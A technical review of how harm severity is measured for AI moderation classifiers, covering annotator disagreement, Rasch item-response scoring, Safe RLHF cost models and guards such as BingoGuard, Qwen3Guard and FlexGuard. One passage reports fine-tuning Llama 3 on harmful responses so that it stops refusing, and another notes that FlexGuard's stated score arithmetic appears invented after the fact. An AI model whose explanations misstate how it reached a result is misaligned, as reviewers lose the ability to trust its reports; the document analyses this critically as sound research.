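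A harm can also be serious and contested. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) studied harms to disabled people in language model output. Their four annotators had lived experience of disability and expertise in areas such as accessibility. They rated how harmful each prompt was from 1 to 5, and prompts about erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it matters, averaged 4.55, among the highest of the twelve categories. But pairs of annotators hardly agreed on whether the models' responses in that category were harmful, with a kappa of 0.18. This is only an illustration, because the category has just ten prompts and the rating describes prompts while the kappa describes responses. A classifier trained on the share of annotators who judged each response harmful would give many of these responses middling scores, which a deployer could easily mistake for moderate harm.

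Perspective does not always estimate agreement well. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Among the comments they examined that Perspective scored high and participants rated low, 82% contained profanity, such as a remark about "damn cultural colloquialisms". Among those that Perspective scored low and participants rated high, 39% were attacks on identity groups and 9% were threats, including one that described how to gas people with car exhaust.

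### Estimating severity and strictness together

Shares also depend on who annotated each input. If two of four tolerant annotators object to one comment and two of four strict annotators object to another, both shares are 0.5, although the first comment is probably worse. Item-response models, which psychologists developed for scoring tests, correct for this by estimating the severity of each comment and the strictness of each annotator from the same data.

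Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied one to 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Instead of asking whether a comment was hate speech, they had 11,143 annotators answer ten questions about it, on matters such as insult, violence and genocide, each with ordered answers. Their model is

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

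P with index k is the probability that annotator j gives comment n the answer k on question i, and the formula compares it with the probability of the next lower answer. θ is the comment's position on the hate speech scale, and δ is the difficulty of the question, which is high if only extreme comments get high answers. α is the annotator's reluctance to give high answers, so a strict annotator, who gives them readily, has a low α. τ is the extra difficulty of moving from answer k − 1 to answer k.

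For a yes-or-no question, we can drop τ, and the probability of "yes" is the sigmoid of θ − δ − α. Suppose δ is 0, and α is 1 for the tolerant annotators above and −1 for the strict ones. A share of 0.5 means that θ − δ − α is about 0, so the model's estimate of θ is about 1 for the first comment and −1 for the second.

Asking several questions also reduces saturation. This invented example gives the probability that an average annotator (α = 0) answers "yes" for each of two hateful comments.

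| Question | Difficulty (δ) | Comment at θ = 1 | Comment at θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it insulting? | −2 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Does it dehumanise a group? | 0 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Does it support killing members of a group? | 3 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

Nearly the same share of annotators find each comment insulting, but the question about killing distinguishes the comments. In the latent-threshold model, each question-annotator pair has its own cutoff, δ + α. Cutoffs spread along the scale provide information about severity throughout it.

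The estimates are meaningful only if the annotators judge overlapping sets of comments. If two groups of annotators judged entirely different comments, adding 2 to every θ and every α in one group would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so nobody could tell whether that group had worse comments or more tolerant annotators. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave each comment to four annotators and mixed the batches so that chains of shared comments connected all the annotators. Each annotator judged 20 new comments and 6 from a common reference set covering the whole scale.

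The resulting scores had a reliability of 94%, which is enough to separate five or six levels of hate speech, so small differences on the continuous scale mean little. Kennedy and colleagues then trained language models to predict a comment's score from its text. The best model predicted the answers to the ten questions and converted them into a score that correlated at 0.843 with the annotators' score. A simpler model that predicted the score directly reached 0.839, so a developer who has such scores can train an ordinary regression on them. Perspective's toxicity score correlated at only 0.655, partly because it measures general rudeness and not hate speech.

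The model makes two strong assumptions. It treats every annotator and question as equally noisy, so it can score a confusing topic as mild. It also puts everything on a single scale, although correlations between the ten answers ranged from 0.93 between genocide and violence to 0.31. A single scale is even harder to defend for harms as varied as insults and chemical weapons. Kim and colleagues kept separate severity ratings for urgency, legal consequences and harm to the person because dangerous medical advice may have no legal consequences, while denying someone the vote may cause no physical danger.

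The method also costs more than a vote. Kennedy and colleagues paid each annotator $7 for 20 new comments and used four annotators per comment, which comes to about $1.40 per comment. The Instagram annotations that Bisharat and colleagues used cost about $0.21 per comment for five grades.

### Comparisons anchored by labels

Annotators can also judge which of two inputs is worse. In the earlier example of the latent-threshold model, with a cutoff of 40 and a σ of 10, almost everyone labels inputs of severity 70 and 90 harmful, so it would take thousands of labels to tell which is worse. If annotators compare the two with the same noise, they pick the more severe one 92% of the time, so ten comparisons would usually be enough to rank them. Jigsaw used this approach for a competition on rating the severity of toxic comments, in which entrants' models had to order pairs of comments the same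 way professional raters had.

Comparisons alone don't show where "harmful" begins. All the inputs might be harmless, with some slightly less harmless than others. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, solved this by combining comparisons with binary labels. Their method fine-tunes a chatbot to be helpful while a second model, the cost model, measures how harmful its responses are. Annotators labelled each response safe or harmful and ranked responses to the same prompt by harmlessness. The cost model gives each response y a number C(y), trained with

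$$L = -\ln\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big) - \ln\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \ln\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here σ is the sigmoid function, y_w is the more harmful response in the pair and y_l the less harmful one, and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe.

The first term is the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two costs. If annotators judge a detailed answer to a dangerous question more harmful than a vague one 95% of the time, and the vague one more harmful than a refusal 88% of the time, the best-fitting differences are about 2.9 and 2.0. Costs of −1 for the refusal, 1 for the vague answer and 3.9 for the detailed one fit these comparisons, and costs of 4, 6 and 8.9 fit them equally well.

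The label terms favor the lower cost for the refusal. Because it is labeled "safe", its label term adds 0.31 to the loss at a cost of −1 and 4.02 at a cost of 4. Dai and colleagues interpret these terms as comparisons with an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and harmful, which has a cost of zero. Harmful responses should have a higher cost than this response, and safe ones a lower cost. The labels therefore set the zero point, while the comparisons between actual responses determine most of the spacing on either side.

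The spacing between scores still comes from disagreement. If every annotator orders a pair the same way, a larger difference always fits better, just as with unanimous labels. Comparisons work better than labels far from the cutoff because annotators can compare two very harmful responses with each other. However, Dai and colleagues only had annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so we can't tell from the comparisons whether an insult with a score of 3 is as bad as a bomb recipe with a score of 3. Annotators would have to compare responses across prompts to establish that.

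On test data from all training rounds, the cost model ordered 70% of pairs as the annotators had and put 86% of responses on the correct side of zero. The annotators agreed on safety judgments only 67% of the time, so the ranking may be close to the best that such data allow. When Dai and colleagues instead used the logits of an ordinary safety classifier as costs, the chatbot's harmlessness improved much less. This suggests the comparisons contain useful information beyond the labels, although the test involved training a chatbot, not setting moderation thresholds. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) later used the same type of cost model.

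Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can overwhelm the labels, since five responses to a prompt have five labels but ten pairs. They say this can push the cost of the worst of several safe responses above zero. But the loss as Dai and colleagues wrote it adds two label terms for every comparison, so the comparisons don't outnumber the label terms. Minimizing the loss also favors correcting such an error, because lowering the costs of all the safe responses by the same amount improves the label terms and leaves the comparisons between those responses unchanged. It also improves any comparison that ranks a harmful response above a safe one.

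Errors could still arise if annotators often rank safe responses as worse than harmful ones, or if the model can't set each cost freely. Pandit and colleagues show safe responses with positive costs, including advice to a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. They attribute these cases to alarming keywords, which could mislead any classifier. They train their own cost model only on binary labels. This removes the possible conflict, but the score is again a label probability, which gives no direct information about which of two harmful responses is worse.

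### How much the annotators' split adds

Bisharat and colleagues used the 9,553 Instagram cyberbullying comments mentioned earlier to measure how much a model gains from learning the full split between annotators. All five annotators chose the same severity grade for 4.1% of the comments, four agreed on another 21.6%, and the annotators were more divided on the remaining three quarters.

The models predicted a probability for each of the grades mild, moderate and severe. To score a prediction, Bisharat and colleagues summed the squared differences between these probabilities and the shares of annotators who chose each grade. This is a Brier score with the annotators' distribution in place of a single label. For example, if a model predicts 10% mild and 90% moderate for a comment that three annotators call moderate and two call severe, the score is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.26.

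Even a perfect model wouldn't score zero, because five annotators are only a sample. If 60% of all possible annotators would say "moderate" and 40% "severe", a model that predicted these shares exactly would still score 0.096 on average against a random group of five. Over the whole dataset, this noise floor is 0.069. The next table shows a series of improvements to a model trained on majority labels.

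| Model | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| With temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| With a 12-parameter map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| With the same kind of map fitted to annotators' distributions | 0.144 | 67% |
| Trained on the distributions, with the map | 0.137 | 70% |
| Noise floor | 0.069 | 100% |

Temperature scaling achieves half of the possible improvement by correcting the original model's overconfidence, without using any information about how annotators split. The 12-parameter map goes further by adjusting the three grades separately, such as by moving some probability from "mild" to "moderate". Retraining on the distributions adds only 0.007, but the retrained model did better in all five repetitions with different random seeds. It also did better at predicting an annotator's answer that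 neither model had seen.

Retraining without the map gave a score of 0.155, worse than the majority-trained model with the map. A team that has a classifier and some individual annotations should therefore fit this kind of map before considering retraining. Fitting it doesn't require several annotations per comment. Bisharat and colleagues got the same score of 0.146 whether they used one label per comment or all five, because the map has few parameters and they had thousands of comments to fit it to. They still needed all five labels per comment to measure the result.

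A test of accuracy would have shown very little of this, because macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three grades) was 0.685 for the model trained on majority labels and 0.696 for the one trained on label distributions.

Bisharat and colleagues repeated the steps on EPIC, where annotators judged whether a text was ironic, and ConvAbuse, which has five levels of abuse in conversations with chatbots. The table gives the share of the possible improvement achieved after each step.

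| Dataset | Temperature scaling | Map fitted to distributions | Training on distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram comments | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| EPIC | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| ConvAbuse | 27% | 22% | 32% |

On the two other datasets, the map did no better than temperature scaling, and on ConvAbuse it did slightly worse. Training on distributions gave a small gain on all three datasets. None of them has yes-or-no labels for harm, so the exact figures may not carry over to a safety classifier. The main result is that most of the improvement comes from correcting overconfidence. That probably does carry over, because safety classifiers are overconfident too.

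The models did worst on unanimous comments, with Brier scores of 0.32 to 0.34, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 where annotators split three to two. A hedged prediction is far from a unanimous answer. A model that predicted the overall frequency of each grade for every comment (54% mild, 41% moderate and 5% severe) would score 0.38 on a unanimously mild comment and 0.006 on one with three votes for mild and two for moderate. Models trained on soft labels seldom predict near-certainty, so they can understate the cases on which everyone agrees. Training on distributions didn't help on the 487 comments with a majority for "severe". Once the map was applied to both models, the one trained on majority labels was slightly closer to the annotators, though the difference was too small to be reliable.

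Despite the better fit, a moderator also can't rely on the model to identify controversial comments. The rank correlation between the model's confidence and annotator disagreement had a magnitude of only 0.12, and using the model's uncertainty to detect controversial comments gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.54, close to guessing. Five votes measure disagreement imprecisely, which lowers both figures. Even so, a predicted share of 0.6 for one comment is weak evidence that people would split over it.

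### Is disagreement signal or error?

Whether to train on annotators' vote shares depends on what their disagreement means. Researchers who favour "data perspectivism" see it as information about how people differ. The older view is that it is error, which a majority vote or an expert should remove.

The survey by Kumar and colleagues supports the perspectivists. Young adults, people who identify as LGBTQ+ and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. In *DisaBench*, each annotator gave the highest ratings to the categories closest to their own disability. The four annotators' median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. We would expect this from people who share a scale but use it differently, although category averages can hide disagreement about individual prompts.

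Other disagreement looks more like error. When most annotators graded an Instagram comment as severe, 27% of the dissenting severity grades were "mild". The instructions reserve "severe" for things such as physical threats, blackmail and stalking, so an annotator who calls a real threat mild has misapplied them. Some may have been careless or read a threat as a joke between friends. Bisharat and colleagues can't tell which, because the dataset doesn't identify annotators.

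A written rubric changes what the share of "harmful" labels means. If annotators give their own opinions, the share estimates what fraction of people would object to the comment. If they apply a rubric, it estimates how often annotators would judge that the comment breaks a rule, and that question may have a correct answer. Suppose 85% of annotators call a comment harmful. If they gave opinions, the right target is 0.85, and a majority vote discards the views of the other 15%. If the comment clearly breaks a written rule and each annotator independently errs 15% of the time, the right target is 1, and a majority vote of five annotators is correct 97% of the time.

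Such slips have little effect on ranking if they are equally common across all inputs. Clear violations would get shares around 0.85 and clearly safe inputs around 0.15, which compresses the scores but keeps their order. The order becomes less accurate when annotators slip more often on some topics than on others.

Rubrics rarely remove all ambiguity. Bisharat and colleagues argue that because their annotators had a rubric with examples, the remaining disagreement reflects the subjectivity of the task and not vague instructions. But the rubric defines "mild" as mildly offensive language and "moderate" as intense, offensive language that includes attacks on personal beliefs or core values, with one example each. Annotators could easily disagree about where "mildly" offensive ends and "intensely" offensive begins, and 69% of disagreements were between neighbouring grades. A more precise rubric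 might have prevented many of these.

Dataset builders can partly separate the two kinds of disagreement if they record who gave each answer. Kennedy and colleagues don't require annotators to agree, because their model accounts for some annotators being stricter than others. They do require each annotator to be consistent, and they removed those whose answers fitted the model poorly. This filters out people who click at random, but it can also remove someone with a coherent view that doesn't fit on a single scale. For that reason, Bisharat and colleagues chose not to filter annotators.

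When annotators come from different groups, a single share also does not show whose opinion it represents. On EPIC, men and women called about the same proportion of texts ironic, but their majority verdicts differed on 26% of texts. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since each group had few annotators per text. Training on distributions brought the predictions closer to both groups' answers, but the fit remained worse for women by the same margin, because a shared model makes only one prediction per text.

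How a team resolves disagreement can also change the harm rate it reports. In *DisaBench*, two annotators judged each of 525 responses and disagreed on 143. Of the responses they agreed on, 17.5% were harmful. Kim and colleagues had a fifth person, who had experience in testing AI systems for harmful behaviour, decide the disputed cases, and the rate across all responses was then 23.6%. Soft labels would count each disputed response as half harmful, which gives a rate of 26.4%.

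## Severity levels and scores written by language models

Soft labels and comparisons require several human judgments per item, but most moderation datasets have only one yes-or-no label per item. Developers who want finer training data often have a language model supply it. The model can write responses at a chosen level of severity, pick out borderline items, or score existing items from 0 to 100 using a rubric.

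### Responses written to a set severity

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) sets out severity rubrics for 11 topics, with a level 0 for safe responses and four levels of harm. The rubrics cover seven aspects of a response, such as whether it discusses a harmful act or explains how to do it, whether it warns against the act, and whether the harm would affect one person or a group. For invasion of privacy, a level 1 response discusses the act, level 2 gives general instructions, level 3 gives detailed instructions, and level 4 gives instructions a reader could act on right away.

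Responses at every severity level are hard to collect, because chatbots refuse most harmful requests and jailbreaking a chatbot doesn't control how severe its answers are. Yin and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 300 harmful responses, which was enough to make it comply. They then used other models to rewrite its answers at each of the four levels, and annotators selected 1,733 rewrites that matched their intended level. The researchers used part of this set to fine-tune separate generators, each for a single severity level.

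In the training data, a response's severity label is the level of the generator that wrote it. Responses that everyone would call harmful can therefore have different targets, which yes-or-no labels don't allow. But nobody checks the labels one by one, so a vague answer from the level 4 generator still gets a 4.

People graded the 988 test responses. On a sample of 200, their agreement was 0.67, measured by a version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives partial credit for near misses. The next table shows the percentage of test responses at each severity level that each of four models flagged as harmful.

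| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| BingoGuard | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 |

The figures for level 1 are low mostly because it includes educational discussion, which many policies allow. Yin and colleagues left such responses out of BingoGuard's yes-or-no training because including them hurt its results on other benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard flag many more responses at level 3 than at level 1, so their scores contain information about severity. But they flag slightly fewer at level 4 than at level 3. Yes-or-no labels give little information about severity far above the cutoff, so we wouldn't expect these guards to separate the top two levels well.

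Yin and colleagues conclude that the probability of "unsafe" is only weakly related to severity. They report that the average probability was above 0.9 at every severity level for both Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard. These averages can't include all the responses, because Llama Guard 3 gave about 90% of level 1 responses a probability below 0.5, which would put its level 1 average below 0.55. The averages presumably cover only flagged responses, which would hide much of the relationship with severity.

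The probabilities did better in another of their tests, which used 279 prompts, each with several responses of different severity. Llama Guard 3's probabilities ranked the responses in the correct order for 223 prompts, and BingoGuard's did so for 199. A random order would be correct at most half the time.

BingoGuard can also output the severity level directly. Its macro-F1 on this task was 78.4, compared with 54.3 for GPT-4o with five examples in its prompt. A model trained only to grade severity reached 69.3, so training on the yes-or-no task as well seems to help with grading. Training on severity doesn't help with the yes-or-no task, although the paper's abstract says that severity levels significantly improve detection. Removing the severity task changed average F1 on three public benchmarks from 84.1 to 84.5, and detection on BingoGuard's own test set from 79.2% to 78.9%. Replacing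 easy training responses with ones that an earlier version had missed raised these two scores by 2.0 and 3.3 points.

### Different meanings of severity

*PKU-SafeRLHF* defines severity by a harm's consequences and the response it would require. People and language models together graded the harmful pairs in a dataset of 265,000 question–answer pairs. Minor harm causes slight discomfort that people can deal with themselves. Moderate harm can seriously injure or kill an individual and requires the government or professionals to step in. Severe harm affects whole groups and requires national or international resources.

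Detailed instructions for killing one person would therefore probably be moderate in *PKU-SafeRLHF* but near the top of BingoGuard's scale, which depends heavily on how usable the instructions are. Combining the two datasets would give a classifier contradictory targets. Some topics also don't cover the whole scale, as *PKU-SafeRLHF* has no severe examples of copyright infringement and no minor ones of human trafficking.

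A classifier trained on these grades had an F1 of 0.81 for moderate harm, 0.67 for severe harm and only 0.49 for minor harm. It found 47% of the minor cases. A strict platform needs to catch those cases because they are closest to the boundary with safe content.

### A middle tier from two classifiers

Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has three verdicts, which are safe, controversial and unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. The team had few such examples, so it found more among its 1.19 million training items by looking for items on which classifiers disagreed.

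The team split the data into two halves. On the first half, it trained two classifiers with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made one stricter than the other. Both then classified the second half. Items that both classified as safe or both as unsafe kept that label, and items on which they disagreed were labelled controversial. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The classifiers labelled only items they hadn't trained on, so they couldn't repeat memorised labels.

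We can work out which items this should select. If p is an item's label probability and we multiply the number of safe training examples by k, an ideal classifier learns a new probability p′ with

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With twice as many safe examples, p′ exceeds 0.5 only if p exceeds 2/3, while with twice as many unsafe examples, p only has to exceed 1/3. The two classifiers therefore disagree on items with a label probability between 1/3 and 2/3. The team chose its proportions on validation data, so the actual range may be wider or narrower.

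The report calls the three verdicts severity levels, but the middle one marks doubt about the label. A trivial insult that clearly breaks the policy would be unsafe, and a request that might help someone make a poison could be controversial. In principle, a calibrated two-way classifier with two thresholds would produce the same three groups. (The report also states that the stricter classifier had extra safe examples, which contradicts both this formula and the team's own finding that extra safe examples make a classifier more permissive.)

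Deployers can treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The team compared the 4-billion-parameter model with a version trained on two labels. The table gives F1 for prompts.

| Benchmark | Two labels | Three labels, strict mode | Three labels, loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
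| Average of all seven benchmarks | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

Neither mode is better than the two-label model on average, but choosing the mode that suits each benchmark raises the average to 89.4. This choice is useful for a deployer who knows how strict their policy is, but the team didn't test whether moving the two-label model's threshold would work as well.

Choosing the better mode for each benchmark also improves Qwen3Guard's headline results. The 8-billion-parameter model's average F1 on English prompts is 90.0 with this choice, but would be 86.2 or 86.3 in one fixed mode. That is slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing guard that had only one mode.

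### How FlexGuard learns a score from 0 to 100

Ding and colleagues train a guard, FlexGuard, to output a score from 0 to 100. They use a language model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, to judge each item in the training data of *Aegis2.0* and WildGuardMix, which have yes-or-no labels. The judge follows a rubric with five tiers, each 20 points wide: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. It starts from the tier's base score (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90) and adds or subtracts a few points, for instance if harmful content makes up most of the text. It also names the harm category and explains its score.

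Sometimes the judge contradicts the dataset, such as by giving 70 to an item labelled safe. Ding and colleagues resolve this by squeezing the scores of safe items into the range 0 to 40 and those of harmful items into 40 to 100. If r′ is the judge's score, the training target is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.4\,r' & \text{if the label is safe}\\ 40+0.6\,r' & \text{if the label is harmful}\end{cases}$$

A judge's score of 70 becomes 28 for an item labelled safe and 82 for one labelled harmful.

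| Judge's score | Target if labelled safe | Target if labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (benign) | 4 (benign) | 46 (moderate) |
| 30 (low) | 12 (benign) | 58 (moderate) |
| 50 (moderate) | 20 (benign) | 70 (high) |
| 70 (high) | 28 (low) | 82 (extreme) |
| 90 (extreme) | 36 (low) | 94 (extreme) |

This method keeps the judge's order among items with the same label, but always puts harmful items at or above safe ones. The dataset's label takes precedence even when it is wrong and the judge is right. For example, *Aegis2.0* counts "Needs Caution" as safe, so those items can't get a target above 40, however dangerous the judge rates them.

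Rescaling also changes what the tiers mean. No item that the judge rates low stays in the low tier. After rescaling, that tier consists almost entirely of safe-labelled items that the judge scored above 50. Deployers should therefore be careful about using the rubric's tier boundaries as thresholds for FlexGuard.

FlexGuard, which is based on Qwen3-8B, then trains in two stages. In the first, it learns to imitate the judge's explanations, categories and rescaled scores. In the second, it learns by reinforcement. It answers each training item eight times, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for a score r̂ when the target is r is

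$$2-\frac{4\,|\hat r-r|}{\max(r,\,100-r)}$$

plus 1 for the correct category or minus 1 for a wrong one. With a target of 82, a score of 82 earns 2, a score of 72 earns 1.51, and a score of 0 earns −2. An answer that is nearly right therefore earns nearly the full reward, whereas a reward for the correct verdict alone would be all or nothing.

As with yes-or-no labels, absolute error discourages intermediate scores for doubtful inputs. Suppose the judge gave 70 to every prompt in a group that FlexGuard can't tell apart. If 60% are labelled safe and 40% harmful, their targets are 28 and 82 respectively, and the average target is about 50. A score of 50 earns an average reward of about 0.65, while a score of 28 earns 0.95. The best score stays at 28 until about 53% of the prompts are labelled harmful, then jumps to 82.

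Ding and colleagues call FlexGuard's score calibrated, meaning that the targets agree with the yes-or-no labels, not that the scores match observed frequencies. FlexGuard writes out its reasoning and then states a rating, so scores can tie and can vary between runs. The paper reports F1 averaged over three runs, but not recall at a strict false-positive limit, where other guards that reason did badly.

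### FlexBench and its three levels of strictness

To test how well guards adapt to different policies, Ding and colleagues built FlexBench, a benchmark of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses from existing datasets. Half the items are benign, and the rest are split evenly among the other four severity tiers. Under the strict policy, everything except benign content is harmful. The moderate policy also allows the low tier, and the loose policy allows everything below the high tier.

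Each guard had a separate threshold for each policy, chosen on validation data. Closed models such as GPT-5 had their instructions changed instead. The table gives F1 scores.

| Method | Prompts: strict | Moderate | Loose | Responses: strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
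| BingoGuard 8B | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 | 74.8 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 81.2 | 73.7 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |

The first row isn't in the paper, but it provides a baseline for the others. If a share h of items is harmful, flagging everything gives an F1 of 2h/(1 + h). Half the items are harmful under the strict policy, so this F1 is 66.67%. Llama Guard 3 scored exactly 66.67% under that policy on both prompts and responses, which suggests that its tuned threshold flagged everything.

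F1 also falls as harmful items become rarer, even if a guard doesn't get worse. A guard with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would have an F1 of 90 under the strict policy and 82 under the loose one. Part of Qwen3Guard's fall from 83.0 to 67.1 on prompts is therefore an effect of the metric. Comparing guards under the same policy is safer. On prompts, FlexGuard is 1 point ahead of Qwen3Guard under the strict policy and 11 points ahead under the loose one.

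We would expect this if Qwen3Guard's training labels put the cutoff for prompts near the strict policy. Its scores would then distinguish benign prompts from mildly harmful ones, but not moderate harm from high. The pattern reverses on responses, where Qwen3Guard is within 3 points of FlexGuard under the moderate and loose policies but 6.6 points behind under the strict one, so its cutoff for responses is probably higher.

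Several of the classifiers compared with FlexGuard could have scored higher than they do in the table. WildGuard's F1 on responses under the moderate policy was 77.5 without tuning and 54.5 with its tuned threshold, the same score as flagging everything. BingoGuard also did better untuned on prompts under the moderate policy (79.1), and Qwen3Guard's untuned loose mode beat its tuned version on responses under all three policies. FlexGuard leads that mode on responses by 5.2 points under the strict policy, 0.5 under the moderate one and 1.7 under the loose one. Qwen3Guard's tuned score also leaves out the probability of "controversial", which should be useful for this task.

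In the paper's appendix, the strict and moderate instructions for judging prompts contain the same decision rule, word for word. If Ding and colleagues used these instructions, the closed models, GPT-5 and Doubao, were also at a disadvantage because they could not tell the two policies apart.

Some percentages in the paper's text are misleading. The 19.2% fall for Qwen3Guard is relative to its strict score, and the absolute fall is 16 points. FlexGuard's advantage over GPT-5 on responses is also given as 9.64%, but the results table shows averages of 80.3 for FlexGuard and 77.4 for GPT-5, a difference of 2.9 points, or 3.7%.

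FlexGuard's figures above use tuned thresholds. With the rubric's boundaries of 20, 40 and 60, F1 under the loose policy falls from 78.3 to 76.6 on prompts and from 82.4 to 77.0 on responses. The rescaling may explain the drop. For an item labelled harmful, a target of 60 corresponds to a judge's score of 33, so a threshold of 60 flags many items that the judge scored as low or moderate.

### Do the scores need real information about severity?

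A developer could give a classifier graded targets without any judge, by drawing them at random. Ding and colleagues tested this with targets that averaged 0.2 for safe items and 0.8 for harmful ones. If p is an input's label probability, its average target is

$$0.8p+0.2(1-p)=0.2+0.6p$$

An ideal classifier trained on log loss would learn this average. It ranks examples in the same order as p, so the random targets make the scores less extreme but can't improve the ranking. The results are consistent with this.

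| Training method | Prompts: average F1 | Worst policy | Responses: average F1 | Worst policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels | 64.3 | 59.5 | 64.6 | 56.2 |
| Random graded targets | 64.6 | 51.9 | 58.5 | 46.7 |
| Judge's scores | 67.0 (misprint?) | 73.1 | 75.3 | 72.8 |
| Judge's scores, rescaled | 77.9 | 72.3 | 77.7 | 74.1 |
| Reinforcement on category only | 69.7 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 56.4 |
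| Full FlexGuard | 81.8 | 78.3 | 80.3 | 75.8 |

On prompts, random targets gave almost the same average as yes-or-no labels but a much lower F1 under the worst policy. On responses, both figures fell. This may be because a model that writes its score as text learns to reproduce the random spread, which adds noise to the ranking. The judge's scores, however, raised the average on responses by 10.7 points, so the improvement comes from information about the items rather than from continuous output alone.

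For prompts, the judge's scores have a reported average of 67.0 and a reported worst result of 73.1. The worst result can't be higher than the average, so at least one number is wrong, and we can't tell how much rescaling helped on prompts. Rescaling added 2.4 points on responses. Reinforcement learning on score error then added 3.9 points on prompts and 2.6 on responses. When Ding and colleagues rewarded only the correct category, the model lost much of what it had learned about severity in the first stage.

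The ablation probably overstates the value of the judge's scores, because the yes-or-no model is weak. Its average of 64.3 on prompts is far below tuned Qwen3Guard's 75.1 and untuned WildGuard's 71.3, although WildGuard was trained on one of the same two datasets. The judge's data also include written explanations and harm categories, which the yes-or-no model didn't get. Training a model on the explanations and yes-or-no verdicts, without scores, would show how much the scores contribute.

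### How good is the judge?

Ding and colleagues had people grade 1,000 training items from scratch. The judge chose the same tier as they did for 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 agreed with people only 51% to 56% of the time. With five tiers, guessing would be right about 20% of the time if the tiers were equally common, so the judge clearly follows the rubric to a large extent, though about a third of its tiers differ from the human ones.

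The judge's scores had a Spearman rank correlation with the human tiers of 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses. As with the medical images, coarse distinctions alone could produce correlations this high. If the five tiers were equally common, a judge that only separated the lowest two from the highest three would have a correlation of 0.87, but it could assign the correct tier to at most 40% of items. The agreement figures are therefore better evidence than the correlations that the judge can make finer distinctions.

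Rescaling reportedly raised agreement to 72.1% for prompts and 65.1% for responses. This is hard to reconcile with tiers of 20 points, because rescaling moves every item the judge rated low, and most of those it rated moderate or high, into another tier. Ding and colleagues may have compared the rescaled scores with people's grades in some other way.

The score would not be a general measure of harm even with perfect agreement, because the rubric bases severity mostly on detail and explicit intent. A complete software piracy tutorial that lists current tools and where to buy them falls in the extreme tier, as does a complete plan for a knife attack. *PKU-SafeRLHF*, by contrast, rates copyright infringement as moderate at worst. A deployer who wants to allow piracy advice but block plans for violence needs separate thresholds for the two categories.

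FlexGuard's explanations also don't reliably show how it reached a score. In the paper's example, a response that describes torture methods gets 94, which the explanation breaks down into a base of 80 plus 8, 3 and 3. The rubric has no base of 80. Its base for extreme content is 90, so the same additions would give 104, which the scale caps at 100. The score is reasonable, but the arithmetic seems to be made up to fit it.

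### Testing a guard on its own rubric

FlexBench uses the same harm categories and rubrics as FlexGuard's training data, and Ding and colleagues list the same judging instructions for both. A language model proposed each benchmark label with an explanation, and annotators then corrected it. This raised their speed from about 25 to 90 items an hour, but people who see a plausible answer first are more likely to accept it. FlexGuard was therefore trained on one set of machine labels and tested on another that annotators had corrected, while the models it was compared with were trained on different policies.

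Human review limits this problem. The paper reports the same agreement between model and annotators, 69.9% and 63.2%, for the benchmark as for the training sample. If these figures describe the benchmark and weren't carried over from the training sample, annotators changed about a third of the proposed labels. But we can't tell how many labels they would have chosen differently without seeing a proposal.

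Tests on public datasets don't use the shared rubric, and FlexGuard's advantage on them is small. Its average F1 on five prompt benchmarks was 84.0, the same as Qwen3Guard in loose mode and slightly below BingoGuard's 84.4. On six response benchmarks, its average F1 was the highest at 88.3, compared with 87.6 for Qwen3Guard in loose mode. But these datasets have yes-or-no labels, so the tests can't measure whether FlexGuard is better at ranking severity.

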